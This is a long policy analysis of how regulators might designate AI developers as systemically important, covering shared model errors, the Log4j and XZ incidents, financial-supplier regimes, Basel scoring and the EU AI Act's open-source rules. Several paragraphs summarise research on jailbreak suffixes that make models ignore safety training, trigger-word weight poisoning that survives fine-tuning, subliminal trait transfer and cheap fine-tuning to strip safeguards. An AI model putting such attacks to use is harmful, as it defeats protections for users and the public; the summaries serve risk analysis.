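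*Chinese AI is a risk for Europe. So is shunning it*, an Economist editorial reprinted in the Hindustan Times, recommends open models to European firms partly because downloaded weights would outlast their developer. But a company that uses DeepSeek's own service would still have to switch hosts if DeepSeek collapsed, though it could keep using the same model. Corrections might also stop once the developer was gone. Users would then have a working model that gradually fell behind, and they would have to find and repair its flaws themselves.

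Public bodies are more cautious about these models. The EU's Joint Research Centre is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure servers, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is also testing some. The tests include American and European systems too (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). Observator News reports that the Commission currently has no plans to use the Chinese models in its everyday work.

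Running a model in Europe protects it from a foreign shutdown but does not fix any flaws in its weights. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, put politically sensitive questions about China to models offered by European companies and collected more than 4,400 answers. He classed 47% of the English answers and 64% of the Chinese answers from the GLM model that Mistral offers as propaganda or refusals. These results come from one writer's tests and depend on what he counted as propaganda, but hosting the model with a French company evidently did not remove the behaviour.

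He found a similar problem in one of Mistral's own models. When he asked Mistral Medium in Chinese about camps in Xinjiang, it denied that they existed or answered just "no" 69 times out of 70, but it never did so in French or English. The two models may have learned from similar Chinese texts, although his tests cannot establish that. If they did, a customer who bought from both developers would not have escaped the bias.

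### Why different models make the same mistakes

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers using the same algorithm, or algorithms that share important parts. Average accuracy can hide the danger. Suppose ten employers each use a program that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the programs' errors are independent, the chance that all ten employers reject a given qualified applicant is one in ten billion. If the employers all use the same program, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, but with a shared program, all ten wrongly reject the same people.

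Hacker and colleagues' argument that unrelated models would at least make different errors assumes that such models are available. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), suggests that there are fewer of them than one would expect from the number of developers. The researchers compared more than 350 language models using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger, more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

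A plausible cause is that developers train on much of the same material. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with smaller prediction systems. When decision-makers trained their systems on the same data, the same individuals were more likely to receive bad outcomes from all of them. The results for sharing a base model were mixed and depended considerably on how each user had adapted it. This limits the monoculture argument, because two products built on the same model do not necessarily fail together.

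Commercial systems show the pattern too. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) used 11 datasets to study products that classify text, images and speech. They repeatedly found inputs that every available product got wrong. Improvements to individual products rarely made these shared failures less common. If every speech recogniser on the market fails to understand a person's accent, switching to another one won't help.

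Monoculture can be harmful even without a breakdown. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that hire from the same pool. Each can rank the applicants with a common algorithm or with its own less accurate evaluators. The algorithm may be the better choice for each firm, yet the two can end up with worse employees overall than if neither had used it. When both use it, the firm that chooses second picks from what is left of the same ranking, with the same mistakes, whereas its own evaluators would bring a fresh judgement. The result is mathematical and holds under particular conditions, so it doesn't show how often real employers are in this position.

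Attackers can exploit weaknesses that models share. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open-weight models to find strings of characters that made those models ignore their safety training, then tried the strings on closed models. The attack worked in 66% of attempts on Google's PaLM 2 but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Both models are long out of date, so the figures matter less than the gap between them, which shows that models don't inevitably share a weakness.

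A derivative model can inherit a flaw more directly, through its weights. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) altered a small language model so that a rare trigger word would produce an answer of the attacker's choice. The hidden behaviour survived when they fine-tuned the model on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would. When the model sorted reviews into positive and negative, the trigger could make it label nearly every negative review positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed, so a normal test would have missed the problem.

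Traits can also pass through training data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers. After they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models, so models derived from the same base are more exposed than unrelated ones. Both experiments planted the trait deliberately, so they show that models can inherit traits, but not how often serious flaws spread this way by accident.

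### Log4j and XZ

Ordinary open-source software has already produced the kind of shared defect that regulators fear from AI. Java programs use Log4j, a free component, to record events. In December 2021, its small, mostly volunteer group of maintainers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over a computer by getting a program to record a specially written line of text. Companies around the world had to find out whether they used Log4j, and many had never knowingly chosen it. *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (Wetter and Ringland of Google, 2021) found that in more than 80% of the affected Java packages, the flaw was more than one level down, inside a component of another component.

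The maintainers published a correction quickly, but the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in July 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for years, perhaps a decade or longer. The users of those copies are like the 20 organisations in the example that never update.

XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system, had for years essentially one maintainer, who was unpaid. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning his trust, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 released two versions with a hidden back door. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March after noticing that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should have. The infected versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux, but if Freund had not investigated the delay, they would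 probably have spread to a large share of the world's servers.

Both incidents show that a project can be critically important with no revenue and hardly any staff. Every size threshold in the earlier sections would have missed both projects. The comparison with AI is less exact for the most widely downloaded open-weight models, because companies as large as Alibaba and Meta publish them. It fits better for small laboratories and for individuals who publish popular modified versions of other people's models.

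A model is also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can usually replace a faulty component with a corrected one that otherwise behaves the same, but new weights may change a model's answers throughout, so anyone who fine-tuned the old version has to repeat the work and test it again. The defect is also harder to understand, because nobody can yet read billions of weights the way experts read XZ's code to work out what the back door did once Freund knew where to look.

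### How financial regulators designate critical suppliers

Financial regulators have had to deal with a similar problem, because banks depend on a few technology companies that bank regulators did not traditionally supervise. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European financial supervisory authorities designate such suppliers as critical. They must consider four criteria:

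- the effect on financial services if the supplier suffered a large failure, given how many institutions use it and the size of their assets;
- how important those institutions are to the financial system;
- whether they rely on the supplier for critical or important functions;
- how hard the supplier is to replace, including the lack of real alternatives and the cost and risk of moving.

The third and fourth correspond closely to the two parts of dependence, and regulators also use substitutability when they score banks. Once the authorities designate a supplier, one of them oversees it and can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. A supplier that does not cooperate with information requests or inspections can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

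The authorities' first list, published in November 2025, names 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Bloomberg, SAP and several telecommunications companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are not on it. Some of the listed companies develop AI models, but the list does not identify AI as a reason for including them.

Under the United Kingdom's critical third parties regime, in force since January 2025, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. The regulators that advise it also look at whether firms could find a substitute. The Treasury had not designated any suppliers by January 2026, and the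 House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay in its report on AI in financial services.

Neither regime sets a training-compute threshold or requires a supplier to be at the frontier, so in principle either could cover a small AI company whose model many banks had built into their payment checks. This makes them the closest existing precedent for a law based on dependence, although they protect only finance and would not help the blood banks.

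DORA relies on information that can be missing for open-weight models. Financial institutions keep a register of their contracts for technology services, and the authorities use the registers to find suppliers that many institutions share. If 40 banks buy access to a model from its developer, the developer appears 40 times. If they buy the same model through a cloud company, the registers show the cloud company, and the developer may appear as a subcontractor. But if all 40 download the weights for free and run them on their own machines, there is no contract to record. A regulator could find this common dependence only by asking the banks which models they run and which original model any modified version is based on.

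## Combining the tests into a designation

A law can use measures of a developer's scale, reach and dependence to decide whether to designate it in four ways. It can cover developers that pass a threshold on all three measures, or on any one of them. It can combine the measures into a weighted score with a single cut-off. Or it can leave the decision to a regulator, usually with a list of factors to consider.

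Fixed thresholds let a developer work out for itself whether the law covers it. A score does too, if the regulator publishes the industry totals, and it lets a high figure on one measure make up for a low figure on another. A regulator's judgement can take in facts that nobody thought to measure, but it is harder for developers to predict.

### How regulators score banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, has the best-known scoring method. Regulators use it every year to identify global systemically important banks, which must then fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money so that they can absorb larger losses. The method has five steps:

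1. Regulators collect data from the 75 or so largest banks in the world, plus any others on the previous year's list.
2. They measure each bank in five categories: size, cross-border activity, links with other financial institutions, complexity, and how hard it would be to replace services such as payments.
3. For each measure, they divide the bank's figure by the total for the sample and multiply by 10,000. This gives the bank's share in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.
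4. They average the five category scores, so each category counts for 20%.
5. A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, and higher scores bring higher capital requirements.

Suppose a bank has €2 trillion of the sample's €100 trillion in total exposures, the measure of size. Its share is 2%, so its size score is 200 basis points. If it scores 150, 100, 50 and 200 in the other four categories, its average is 140, and it goes on the list.

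The shares in a sample of 75 banks add up to 10,000, so the average score is 133, just above the cut-off of 130. Only about 30 banks usually reach the cut-off, because a few banks hold very large shares. National regulators can also propose adding a bank that scores below it, but the Basel Committee expects this to be rare.

### Three developers under four rules

The same arithmetic works for AI developers. Suppose a regulator collects data from 20 of them. Together they spend $100 billion a year on AI research and have 5 billion monthly users, counting a person once for each developer whose model they use. The regulator measures dependence by counting the organisations that would need more than 30 days to replace their model or correct a serious fault in it, and finds about 40,000.

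Three of the 20 developers are very different from one another. A hosted provider runs a popular chatbot and sells access to its model. An open-weight company publishes a model that others build into their apps. A non-profit laboratory has published a small language model that 4,000 hospitals and clinics use to summarise patients' records. The table gives each developer's figures, with its share of the total in basis points (bp).

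| | Hosted provider | Open-weight company | Non-profit laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research spending | $10 billion (1,000 bp) | $1.5 billion (150 bp) | $50 million (5 bp) |
| Monthly users | 500 million (1,000 bp) | 600 million (1,200 bp) | 500,000 (1 bp) |
| Dependent organisations | 3,000 (750 bp) | 2,400 (600 bp) | 4,000 (1,000 bp) |
| **Average score** | **917 bp** | **650 bp** | **335 bp** |

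With 20 developers, the average score is 500, so a cut-off of 500 is roughly as strict as the one for banks. For the rules with separate thresholds, suppose these are $2 billion in spending, 100 million users and 1,000 dependent organisations.

| Method | Hosted provider | Open-weight company | Non-profit laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three thresholds | covered | not covered | not covered |
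| Any one threshold | covered | covered | covered |
| Score of 500 or more | covered | covered | not covered |
| Judgement, by a regulator worried about shutdowns | covered | not covered | not covered |
| Judgement, by a regulator worried about slow repairs | not covered | covered | covered |

The last two rows have opposite results although both regulators have the same data. As in the earlier example of 100 organisations, a shutdown does more harm with a hosted model, and a defect does more harm with an open-weight one. A law that relies on the regulator's judgement should therefore specify which of these dangers to prevent.

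More organisations depend on the laboratory than on either of the others, but it scores too low to be covered because two thirds of the weight goes to measures on which it has almost nothing. If dependence counted for half and the other measures for a quarter each, the laboratory would score 502 and the law would cover it. The data do not show which weights are right. Equal weighting is itself a judgement that size and popularity together matter twice as much as dependence.

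A simpler remedy is to cover any developer with at least 10% of the dependent organisations, whatever its total score. The Basel Committee does the reverse by capping the score for hard-to-replace services at 500 basis points, because a few banks dominate that category and would otherwise get very high totals from it alone. The cap matters less for banks, because a bank that dominates payments is usually large in other ways too, whereas an AI developer can be tiny and still be hard to replace.

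Missing data can also change the result. If the regulator can count only the 10 million people who registered with the open-weight company, that company's share of users falls from 1,200 basis points to 20 and its score from 650 to 257. The law then no longer covers the company, even though its model is the same. A score would be fair to closed developers only if hosts had to report the users of open models, as Röttger and colleagues proposed.

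### What the court required in the MetLife case

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council relies on judgement. It can designate a nonbank company if financial distress at the company, or the nature of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability. The Dodd-Frank Act lists ten factors for the council to consider, such as the company's debts and its links with other large firms, and the council can add others. Two thirds of the members, including the Treasury secretary, must vote for a designation, and the company can challenge it in court.

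The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, the last of them the insurer MetLife. MetLife sued, and on 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled the designation. She found three faults:

- In its 2012 guidance, the council had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case it assumed the distress and examined only the consequences, without acknowledging that it had changed its approach.
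- It had added up what other firms stood to lose without allowing for collateral and other protections, and had not estimated how large the actual losses would be or how they would destabilise markets.
- It had refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

The government appealed, but the two sides ended the case by agreement in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on these points. The council had released the other three companies by October 2018.

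The second fault is the most relevant to AI. A regulator that justifies a designation by citing a model's 400 million users is making much the same mistake as the council. That figure is a gross exposure, which leaves out how many users could switch to another model within a day. To survive a similar challenge, the regulator would need evidence of who would lose what, and for how long. For an open-weight developer, it would have to base most of its case on defects rather than on the developer's collapse.

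The judge's objection to assuming distress is harder to apply to AI developers. Analysts can use an insurer's accounts to estimate how likely it is to run out of money. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate the chance that a model will develop a serious fault next year, so an AI regulator may have to assume that a fault occurs and study its effects. The judgment does not rule this out, since part of the council's mistake was to depart from its own published guidance without explanation. But a regulator that plans to make this assumption should announce it before it designates anyone.

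Cost would matter most for small developers. If the duties cost $5 million a year, that would equal 0.05% of research spending for the hosted provider in the example and 10% for the non-profit laboratory. Congress could tell a regulator whether to take this into account. Leaving the question to guidance produces unstable rules. The council's 2019 guidance required it to weigh costs and the likelihood of distress, its 2023 guidance dropped both requirements, and its March 2026 proposal would largely restore them.

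### The AI Act's procedure

The EU combines an automatic test with judgement. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it meets "any of the following conditions". The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above the compute threshold. The second is that the Commission decides it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

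Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must first notify the Commission within two weeks. If the provider doesn't, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out, and can fine the provider.

A provider that disagrees can send arguments with its notification. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and advises it to submit evidence such as benchmark results, or forecast results if the model is unfinished. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts them, the additional duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

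A provider cannot avoid designation by making its model safer. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that safeguards help a provider manage a systemic risk, but the model still presents one. This avoids rewarding a company for safeguards that may later fail, and it gives two equally capable models the same status even if one is much better protected.

The Commission can designate a model below the compute line on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of this designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

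For these decisions, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and abilities, and two concern its reach. None covers how quickly users could replace the model. The Commission could perhaps treat the non-profit laboratory's 4,000 hospitals as evidence of "impact", but little in the criteria would support this. The Commission can amend the annex, so it could add dependence as a criterion without a new law.

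As of early October 2026, no public source shows that the Commission has used its power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but allows it to protect trade secrets, so a designation might not become public at once. The lack of a known designation is unsurprising, because the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, and Bertuzzi reported that it had given the designation criteria low priority.

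### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

On the simpler reading of Article 51, a model with high-impact capabilities has systemic risk and nothing more needs to be proved. The words "any of the following" support this reading. Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact and a danger that can spread at scale through the products built on the model. Otherwise, they point out, the law would cover all of the most advanced models, even one with near-perfect safeguards.

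The rest of the Act supports them well. Under Recital 112, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a model that meets the threshold for high-impact capabilities "should be presumed" to have systemic risk, and a presumption allows exceptions. Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model meets the capability requirement but presents no systemic risk, which would be pointless if capabilities alone determined systemic risk.

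In practice, the difference is small. The Commission accepts that a provider may make this argument but refuses to consider safeguards as part of it, so the model with near-perfect safeguards would still be covered. The exception might help the provider of a very capable model that only three chip makers can use, and only to design circuits. It would rarely help an open-weight developer, because anyone can put a published model to new uses.

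A second disagreement, over whether the Commission can designate a popular model that is well behind the frontier, has larger consequences for systemic importance. The European Commission describes its power as a way to capture models with "an impact equivalent to the most advanced models", and includes the number of users among the criteria. By that description, it could designate the open-weight company in the example mainly for its 600 million users. But Hacker and colleagues think the criteria are still limited by a definition of systemic risk that covers only dangers specific to the most advanced models. If they are right, the company could challenge its designation by arguing that older and weaker models pose the same danger.

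They recommend that the Act define systemic risk by the harm a model could cause, and separately choose which developers have extra duties, using thresholds for compute, capability, release date or company size. Legislators could still exempt small companies to save them money, but they would have to defend the exemption as a policy choice and could no longer imply that small companies' models are harmless.

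### Staying below a threshold

Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the idea that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Some banks reduce their scores by shrinking certain activities at the end of the year, when regulators measure them, and expanding them again in January. In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead.

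Companies sometimes escape designation by reducing the risk that the law was meant to address. GE Capital, another of the four companies that the US council designated, sold businesses until it had less than half its former assets, which left the financial system less exposed to its failure. The council removed its designation in June 2016. But an AI developer does not make anyone safer by training a model with 9.9 × 10^24 operations instead of 10^25.

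A developer can also escape coverage by dividing its users between models. Suppose a law covers any model with more than 100 million users, and a company has 120 million. If the company sends half of them to one model and half to a slightly different one, the law covers neither, even though both may share the same flaw. Counting all of a developer's users together would prevent this, as would combining the users of all models that come from the same original weights.

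Affiliate rules deal with simple attempts to split a company, but they apply only when one entity controls another. A company could hand its open-weight model to an independent foundation and pay for the foundation's work without controlling it. The company's revenue would not count towards the foundation's size, but hospitals that use the model would depend on it as much as before. A test based on dependence is therefore harder to avoid by restructuring than one based on revenue or spending.

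The Commission's rules on modified models leave a similar gap. A company that modifies another provider's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, and an unrelated company trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold. But the first company stayed below the threshold, and the second used only 31% of the original compute, so neither automatically has the duties for systemic risk. If the second company was working on the first one's behalf, the Commission would count all the training together. Otherwise, the Commission would have to argue that the change was significant enough to make the second company a provider despite the one-third guideline, or use its untested power of designation.

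### Keeping the numbers up to date

The EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to the explanatory site artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the number of models above 10^25 FLOP grows as projected, an office planned for so few providers would have to supervise many more.

The Commission can raise the threshold or add others through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects, normally within three months. American legislatures have been less willing to hand over such powers. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but changing the $100 million cost threshold would have required a new law.

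A problem with raising the line is that the EU's category covers the most advanced models, so a model can drop out because a rival releases something better. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target, since the older model's risks and users may not have changed.

A score based on shares updates automatically but moves in a similar way. Suppose the open-weight company grows from 600 million users to 660 million while the industry total doubles to 10 billion. Its share of users falls from 12% to 6.6%, and its score falls from 650 to 470, below the cut-off. The law stops covering the company even though 60 million more people use its model. Adding a fixed threshold, such as 500 million users, would keep it covered.

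A designation also needs a clear way to end. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can withdraw a designation if a service stays below the user threshold for a year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The waiting period stops a company from moving in and out of the rules every time its user count crosses the threshold.

### The implied promise of rescue

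Designation can make a company look safer to its lenders. An official statement that its failure would cause widespread harm suggests that the government might pay to prevent it. Lenders may then charge the company less than its risks justify, which gives it an advantage over smaller rivals and less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard.

*Are AI Companies Too Big to Fail?*, an opinion piece on Zhang's personal blog, applies three tests from banking to the largest AI companies: size, connections with other firms, and whether society could function without them. Zhang finds the companies huge and closely linked, citing Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI's $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, but concludes that AI is not yet essential. Those deals mostly show who would lose money if OpenAI failed. A hospital that uses OpenAI's model could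 also suffer, but a government could protect the hospital without compensating investors.

MetLife fought its designation in court for years, which suggests that the promise of rescue is not always worth much. The company presumably expected the extra rules to cost more than it would save through cheaper borrowing. A heavily indebted AI developer might expect the savings to exceed the cost.

After the 2008 crisis, regulators made the largest banks write "living wills", plans for an orderly closure without a bailout. Regulators could require a hosted AI provider to arrange for another company to run its models for, say, six months after it failed. An open-weight developer's plan would mainly have to name someone to take over correcting the weights. For the non-profit laboratory, that might be a few engineers on public salaries, which would cost far less than rescuing a large company.

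### Naming AI as critical infrastructure

Some proposals offer support openly. The US federal government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and financial services. A 2026 report by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, described in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, recommends adding AI. The sector would include leading models and their weights, data centres and specialised chips. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would lead efforts to protect it from cyberattacks.

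The benefits include security software, warnings about current threats, and help with recovering from an attack, often for free. Companies in these sectors can also take on duties. For example, a 2022 law allows CISA to require them to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. But the designation is mainly meant to protect companies from attackers. It would not require a developer to test its model for biased answers or to warn customers before withdrawing it.

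Two former officials told CyberScoop that they expect leading AI models or companies to come under the critical infrastructure system eventually, though both saw difficulties. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure security at the Department of Homeland Security, predicted that government departments would fight over who would be in charge, and noted that the space and cloud industries have also asked for their own sectors. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, said the existing 16 sectors already work very differently from one another. A new sector may not be necessary, because ANCHOR-CI, a programme that started in July 2026, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

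A company that expects designation to bring only burdens has a reason to stay below the threshold, but a small laboratory may want to be designated if it would receive free security help. The volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, for instance, needed help far more than additional rules. Offering support could therefore make it easier to find small developers that many organisations depend on, since some would come forward themselves.

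The report's definition of the sector would suit such developers better than a revenue test. It covers organisations, facilities and technologies whose "primary purpose" is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. A non-profit laboratory that does nothing else would qualify, however small. Meta as a whole might not qualify, because it earns most of its money from advertising. Its AI data centres and models probably would.

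## What current law asks of open-source developers

The EU's AI Act explicitly exempts open-source developers from some duties, unless their model falls into the systemic-risk category. The US state laws on frontier AI apply regardless of a model's licence, but most open-source developers fall outside them because they train smaller models or earn too little.

### What the AI Act's exemption removes

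The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that want to build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of automated copying of their work;
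- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The exemption covers the technical documentation and the information for other companies. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. Every provider must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, an exempt provider based outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. The exemption remains in place after the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

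The guidelines defend the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and economic growth, and that publishing a model already provides much of the transparency that documentation is meant to achieve. Publication doesn't necessarily reveal what data the provider used or whether it respected copyright, so the duties concerning data and copyright still apply.

The argument about transparency is only partly convincing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that technical documentation includes the training process, computing resources and energy consumption. An exempt provider does not have to publish any of these. It could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and never reveal how close it came to the 10^25 threshold. Every provider must cooperate with the Commission, so the AI Office can still request this information, but it would first have to suspect that the model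 warranted a request.

The exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Releasing the weights does not replace this work, because people who download them can see how to run the model but cannot tell whether it would help someone make a biological weapon without testing it.

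The Act adds these duties and also ends the whole open-source exemption, so an open-source provider that crosses the threshold takes on more new duties than a closed one. It must start writing the documentation that a closed provider already keeps, and appoint a representative if it is outside the EU. The AI Office needs the documentation because it has to know how a provider trained and tested a model to judge whether the provider's risk assessment is sound.

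### Licence terms and payment

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence counts as open-source only if it lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies to get a further licence once they have a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Meta would have to document the model as if it were closed.

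A provider may require users to credit it, or to release modified versions under the same terms. It may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. It may check users' identities for security, but may not turn people away because of their country of origin.

The exemption also requires the provider to offer the model for free. The guidelines do not count a model as free if academics can use it at no charge but businesses must pay, or if users must buy support to get access. The same applies if the model is available only on the provider's own website and people must pay or view advertisements there. The provider may still sell optional services, including premium versions with extra features.

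Collecting personal data from users also counts as payment, unless the provider does it solely for security and gains nothing commercially. This makes it harder to measure a model's reach, because a developer that required people to register before downloading, just to find out who was using its model, could lose the exemption. A separate rule allowing registration for this purpose would remove the conflict.

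These guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they do not bind the courts. A provider that disagrees with the Commission about its licence could ask the EU's Court of Justice to decide.

### Modifying another developer's model

A company that modifies a published model becomes a provider itself only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission uses its one-third rule as an indication of whether a modification meets that test.

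The start-up that fine-tunes a model on court judgments is far below this threshold. Suppose the original model has 49 billion active parameters and took 10^25 operations to train. Fine-tuning it on 2 billion tokens of judgments takes about 5.9 × 10^20 operations. The threshold is a third of the original training compute, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is more than 5,000 times higher. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

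It chose a fraction because training on the same extra text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed number would therefore give different results for the same modification depending on the model's size.

The fraction is hard to apply if the original developer keeps its training compute secret. A company that cannot find out or estimate the figure must use a default limit, which is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^24 operations. A company that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24 before it becomes a provider, but one that has to use the default has a limit of 3.3 × 10^22, about 90 times lower. The open-source exemption makes this problem more likely because it excuses the original developer from documenting its compute. Many developers do publish the number of parameters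 and training tokens, which is enough for an estimate.

Compute is also a poor guide to some dangerous changes. Fine-tuning the same 49-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens to remove its safeguards takes about 3 × 10^18 operations, roughly a millionth of the limit. The Commission could still argue that this significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the one-third rule is only an indication. But few people who remove a model's safeguards will have checked whether doing so makes them providers.

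A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, so the company must also notify the Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk.

### Five cases

The table shows how these rules apply to five kinds of organisation, assuming each makes its model or software available in the EU under an open-source licence.

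| Organisation | Is it the model's provider? | Duties below systemic risk | Duties with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with open weights and a paid service | yes | copyright policy, training summary | all |
| Non-profit laboratory | yes, if it acts commercially | copyright policy, training summary | all |
| Volunteers who maintain a software library | no | none as a provider | none as a provider |
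| Host of another developer's model | usually not | none as a provider | none as a provider |
| Firm that modifies another's model | only after a significant change | copyright policy and training summary for the change | all, for the modified model |

The company in the first row keeps the exemption as long as customers can run the model without its paid service. Its position is less clear if it also sells a stronger version whose weights it never publishes. The European Commission allows premium versions and treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model, so the stronger version might share the exemption. But the Act exempts models that a provider has released openly, and nobody can download this one. Excluding the stronger version fits the exemption's purpose better, because the public learns little about a model it cannot inspect.

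The non-profit laboratory's obligations depend mainly on whether it supplies its model in the course of a commercial activity. According to the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, a non-profit organisation can do so, depending on factors such as how regularly it supplies products. A laboratory that publishes a new model every few months for businesses to use is probably acting commercially. If it restricts the model to academic research to limit misuse, it loses the open-source exemption and has to write technical documentation that it could have avoided with an unrestricted licence.

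Neither of the remaining duties would help much if 4,000 hospitals used the laboratory's model and it proved faulty. Meyers and colleagues point out that providers of models without systemic risk do not have to monitor them after release. The Act also does not require these providers and the companies that build on their models to tell one another about serious incidents. The same gap exists for closed models, but their developers can at least see how customers use them.

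The volunteers' library, which might load a model's weights and run them on different kinds of chips, is ordinary software, so the duties for general-purpose models don't apply to it. Even if the library counted as part of an AI system, Article 2 of the Act exempts systems released under open-source licences. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exception "surprisingly limited" because it excludes prohibited and high-risk systems, among others. A company that sells a high-risk system normally needs a written agreement with its suppliers about sharing information, but Meyers and colleagues note that suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The volunteers could therefore be as important as the maintainer of XZ Utils and have no duties under the AI Act.

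A host does not become a model's provider merely because someone else uploads the model to its website. The guidelines give this example, and the developer who uploaded the model remains responsible. A host can take over that responsibility only if the developer has clearly prohibited use of the model in the EU. In that case, a company that builds the model into its own product and sells it there, such as a cloud company offering a chatbot, becomes the provider. That company would probably not qualify for the open-source exemption, since the developer's licence restricts where people can use the model.

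Meyers and colleagues think hosts could be pivotal for monitoring risks, and criticise the Act for barely considering them.

### US state laws and federal bills

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a frontier developer that does not depend on how a model is licensed. California's SB 53 has no exemption for open models, and its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, so publishing weights counts. The act's requirement that large developers explain how they protect model weights does distinguish released weights from unreleased ones, which is one of the details that make its duties workable for open developers.

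An exemption would currently make little difference to most open-source developers. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the states' threshold. Ai2 trained the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on about 6 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Neither model would make its developer a frontier developer.

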